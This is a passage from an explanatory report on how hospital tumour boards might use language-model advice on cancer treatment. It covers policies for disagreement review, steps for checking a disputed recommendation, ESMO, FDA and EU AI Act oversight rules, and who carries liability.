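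The policy also requires someone to recognise which cases are routine. A frail patient looks routine if nobody has recorded the frailty. Clinicians sort the cases under the British scheme, which would be sensible here too. Konzmann and colleagues consider current models mature enough to assist with routine cases but not to decide them alone.

A test on 35 invented cases of endometrial cancer supports that caution. In *Head-to-Head Benchmarking of Three LLMs in Endometrial Cancer Decision-Making*, which ASCO AI in Oncology published in 2026, 23% to 54% of answers had a major safety problem, depending on the model. The researchers then gave the models the full guideline for 12 cases that none had answered fully correctly. In those cases, Gemini's safety problems fell from eight to none and Claude's from ten to four, while ChatGPT's stayed at five. All three were versions available in March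 2026, and newer models may do better. But clinicians can't assume that even an AI with the right guideline will handle simple cases safely.

**The AI gives a second opinion on every case.** An AI can read every document for every patient and may notice something a tired board has missed. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, the models' advice was useful for checking whether the information submitted to the board was complete. The benefit depends on whether the members can tell good advice from bad. In the imaginary hospital, they would still make 10 errors if they rejected all of the advice, and 16 if they accepted all of it. They would also have to read 100 opinions, 77 of which would agree with their own.

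**Disagreement triggers a review.** The board decides first and sees the AI's advice only if it differs. This protects the board's independence and focuses effort on the cases most likely to contain an error. The hospital would have 23 disagreements to review, half of them routine. If a second board of the same quality decided these cases, total errors would fall from 10 to about 4.

That result depends heavily on the assumption that the board and the AI never make the same error. With the shared errors described earlier, the AI would agree with five of the board's six errors in complex cases, so those five would never trigger a review. A hospital could also review a random sample of the cases in which the two agreed, say one in twenty. This would miss most shared errors, but it would show how common they were.

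The last policy, with random checks added, seems the most promising for complex patients, because it uses the AI's advice without requiring the board to trust it. However, this argument relies on invented numbers, and no published trial appears to have compared the policy with the others. A hospital that could not keep up with the reviews might do better to review only disagreements that could cause serious harm.

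### Reviewing a disagreement

A review should begin with quick steps that often settle the matter. In the earlier example of the 82-year-old woman with colon cancer, the board recommends capecitabine alone and the AI adds oxaliplatin.

#### Check the facts

Someone should compare the case summary with the full record, including the stage, the dates of blood tests, earlier treatment, other illnesses and performance status. In ESMO Daily Reporter's *Harnessing Large Language Models in oncology*, the oncologist Miriam Koopman warns that gaps in a record can lead a model to invent clinical details. Models also do not always flag missing information. When the researchers deliberately left a decisive fact out of six of the endometrial cases, Gemini requested more information in five, and ChatGPT and Claude in three each.

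If the summary left out the woman's difficulty standing up, the reviewer should add it and ask the AI again. The reviewer should add every relevant fact, not only those that support the board. Otherwise the reviewer could easily keep adding reasons for caution until the AI agreed. The board should also reconsider its own plan in light of anything new.

#### Name the type of disagreement

If the two still differ, the next step depends on how they differ.

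| Type of disagreement | Usual response |
|---|---|
| The AI has ignored a recorded fact or broken a clear guideline without good reason | Override |
| The board has overlooked something that the AI noticed | Defer on that point |
| A decisive test or document is missing | Escalate by getting it |
| Both plans are acceptable, or they weigh benefit and harm differently | Ask the patient |
| There is little evidence, and other boards might well disagree | Consider a reference centre |

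The Mainz head and neck study includes some examples of the first type. The models sometimes mistook a biopsy for an operation that had left cancer behind, or treated a diagnostic tonsillectomy as an attempt to cure the tumour. A clinician can spot such a mistake in a minute from the operation notes, without a second board. The AI's explanation is useful even if its recommendation is wrong, because it can show which fact the model got wrong.

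A single recommendation may contain more than one type of advice. A board could reject an AI's choice of drugs and still order the heart scan it suggested, so the reviewer should consider each part separately.

#### Judge the harm

The reviewer should then ask what would happen to the patient if each plan were wrong. A disagreement about the date of a scan can usually wait for the next appointment. If one plan aims for a cure and the other does not, the case deserves a full review even if the board is confident.

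It also matters whether doctors can change course later. They can stop a drug after the first cycle if the side effects are too severe, but they cannot undo an operation. If time is short and the disagreement remains, it is often safer to start with the plan that keeps more options open.

#### Ask the patient

Some disagreements end once the patient states her preference. If the woman refuses infusions, oxaliplatin is no longer an option, so there is no point in asking another hospital about it. If she is undecided, her doctor can explain how each plan would affect her risks of recurrence and of a hospital stay, since neither the board nor the AI can determine how much each risk matters to her.

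The doctor should present both plans to the patient only if both are acceptable. If one is based on a misread scan, offering her the choice would leave her to do the board's job.

#### Consult a reference centre

A specialist centre is most useful when the possible harm is serious, there is time to wait, and either the tumour is rare or the evidence is limited. The board should send the full scans and pathology, not just the summary given to the AI, and should withhold both the AI's recommendation and its own until the centre has formed a view. Otherwise the second opinion may not be independent.

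The centre's answer will not always settle the question, because specialist centres can also disagree with each other. The board should therefore ask for the centre's reasons and for any other treatments it would consider reasonable. If the centre recommends a third plan, this may mean only that more than one plan is reasonable, in which case the decision goes back to the patient with better information.

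### Guidance and regulation

The oncology society ESMO published its first guidance on language models in October 2025. A panel of 20 experts agreed on 23 statements covering tools for patients, tools for clinicians and systems that run in the background of hospital records. *ESMO guidance on the use of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice* (2025) says that tools supporting clinicians' decisions need formal validation, a clear account of their limits and explicit human accountability, and it warns against unsupervised or unvalidated use of language models.

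These conditions allow a second opinion on every case or a review triggered by disagreement, but are hard to reconcile with an AI that decides routine cases alone. An AI that runs silently until it disagrees with the board would probably also count as a background system, which ESMO wants tested before use, monitored continuously and validated again when the hospital changes its processes or data sources. The guidance covers systems that assist under human oversight and leaves autonomous ones to future guidance.

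In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision support software as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is not legally binding, explains which software is exempt. To be exempt, a system must support a professional's judgement, let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, and not analyse medical images or signals itself. The FDA also recommends that the system point out missing or unexpected data, which would help with the first step of a review.

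In the United States, a tumour board system could be regulated as a medical device or exempt. Software that takes a patient's reported EGFR result and lists approved lung cancer drugs can be exempt, but software that analyses the genetic sequence to find the mutation is a device. A system like HemaGuide, which scores mutations, might therefore need FDA review, depending on how it obtains and uses the genetic data.

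The rules also affect how a system presents its advice. A ranked list of treatments can be exempt from the device requirements. For a system that gives only one recommendation, the FDA does not intend to enforce those requirements if only that option is clinically appropriate and the system meets the other criteria. National Law Review points out that the FDA does not explain in the guidance how it will judge this. Complex cases often have more than one appropriate option, so developers have a reason to offer lists. But the radiology experiment with ranked diagnoses showed that a list does not necessarily leave the clinician freer to disagree.

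The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets a more direct duty of oversight. Makers of high-risk systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. Hospitals that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties would be hard to reconcile with a system that a board could not realistically overrule because the board lacked time or could not see the reasons for the output.

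The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules for medical devices may also change before then. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline 2026 R2* (2026) notes that the European Commission must specify which of the Act's requirements may be limited for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate.

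The Act may also not cover some of the systems that boards are most likely to try. Most of the studies of language models tested general chatbots that their makers do not sell for medical use, and these may not count as medical devices. Hospitals that allow them will need their own rules on who checks the output.

### Liability

The evidence on who would be liable for a wrong decision is mainly opinion. *AI Is a Copilot, Not a Decision Maker, Oncology Panel Says* (Gallagher, 2026) reports a discussion among leaders of American cancer practices. Johnetta Blakely of Tennessee Oncology said she should be responsible for any order with her name on it, and that it was unclear whether software makers would share the liability. Larry Bilbrey of OneOncology described a recent contract with Anthropic that places no liability on the vendor. He expects such terms to shift the risk to practices and doctors.

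The clinician may carry the risk whether or not the board follows the AI. If a doctor overrides the AI and turns out to be wrong, the file will show that they were advised otherwise. A doctor who defers to it may have to explain why they put its advice above the board's. *Oncologists' knowledge, attitudes and needs about artificial intelligence in clinical oncology*, a 2026 survey in Luxembourg, suggests that believing doctors are liable could lead to hesitancy and defensive practice. In a disputed case, that might mean ordering unnecessary tests or choosing whichever plan is easier to defend.

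Neither source shows how a court would rule. For now, the most practical protection is probably a record of what the AI recommended, which facts it was given and why the board agreed or disagreed. This record would help anyone who later has to judge the decision and give researchers the reasons that most board minutes leave out.
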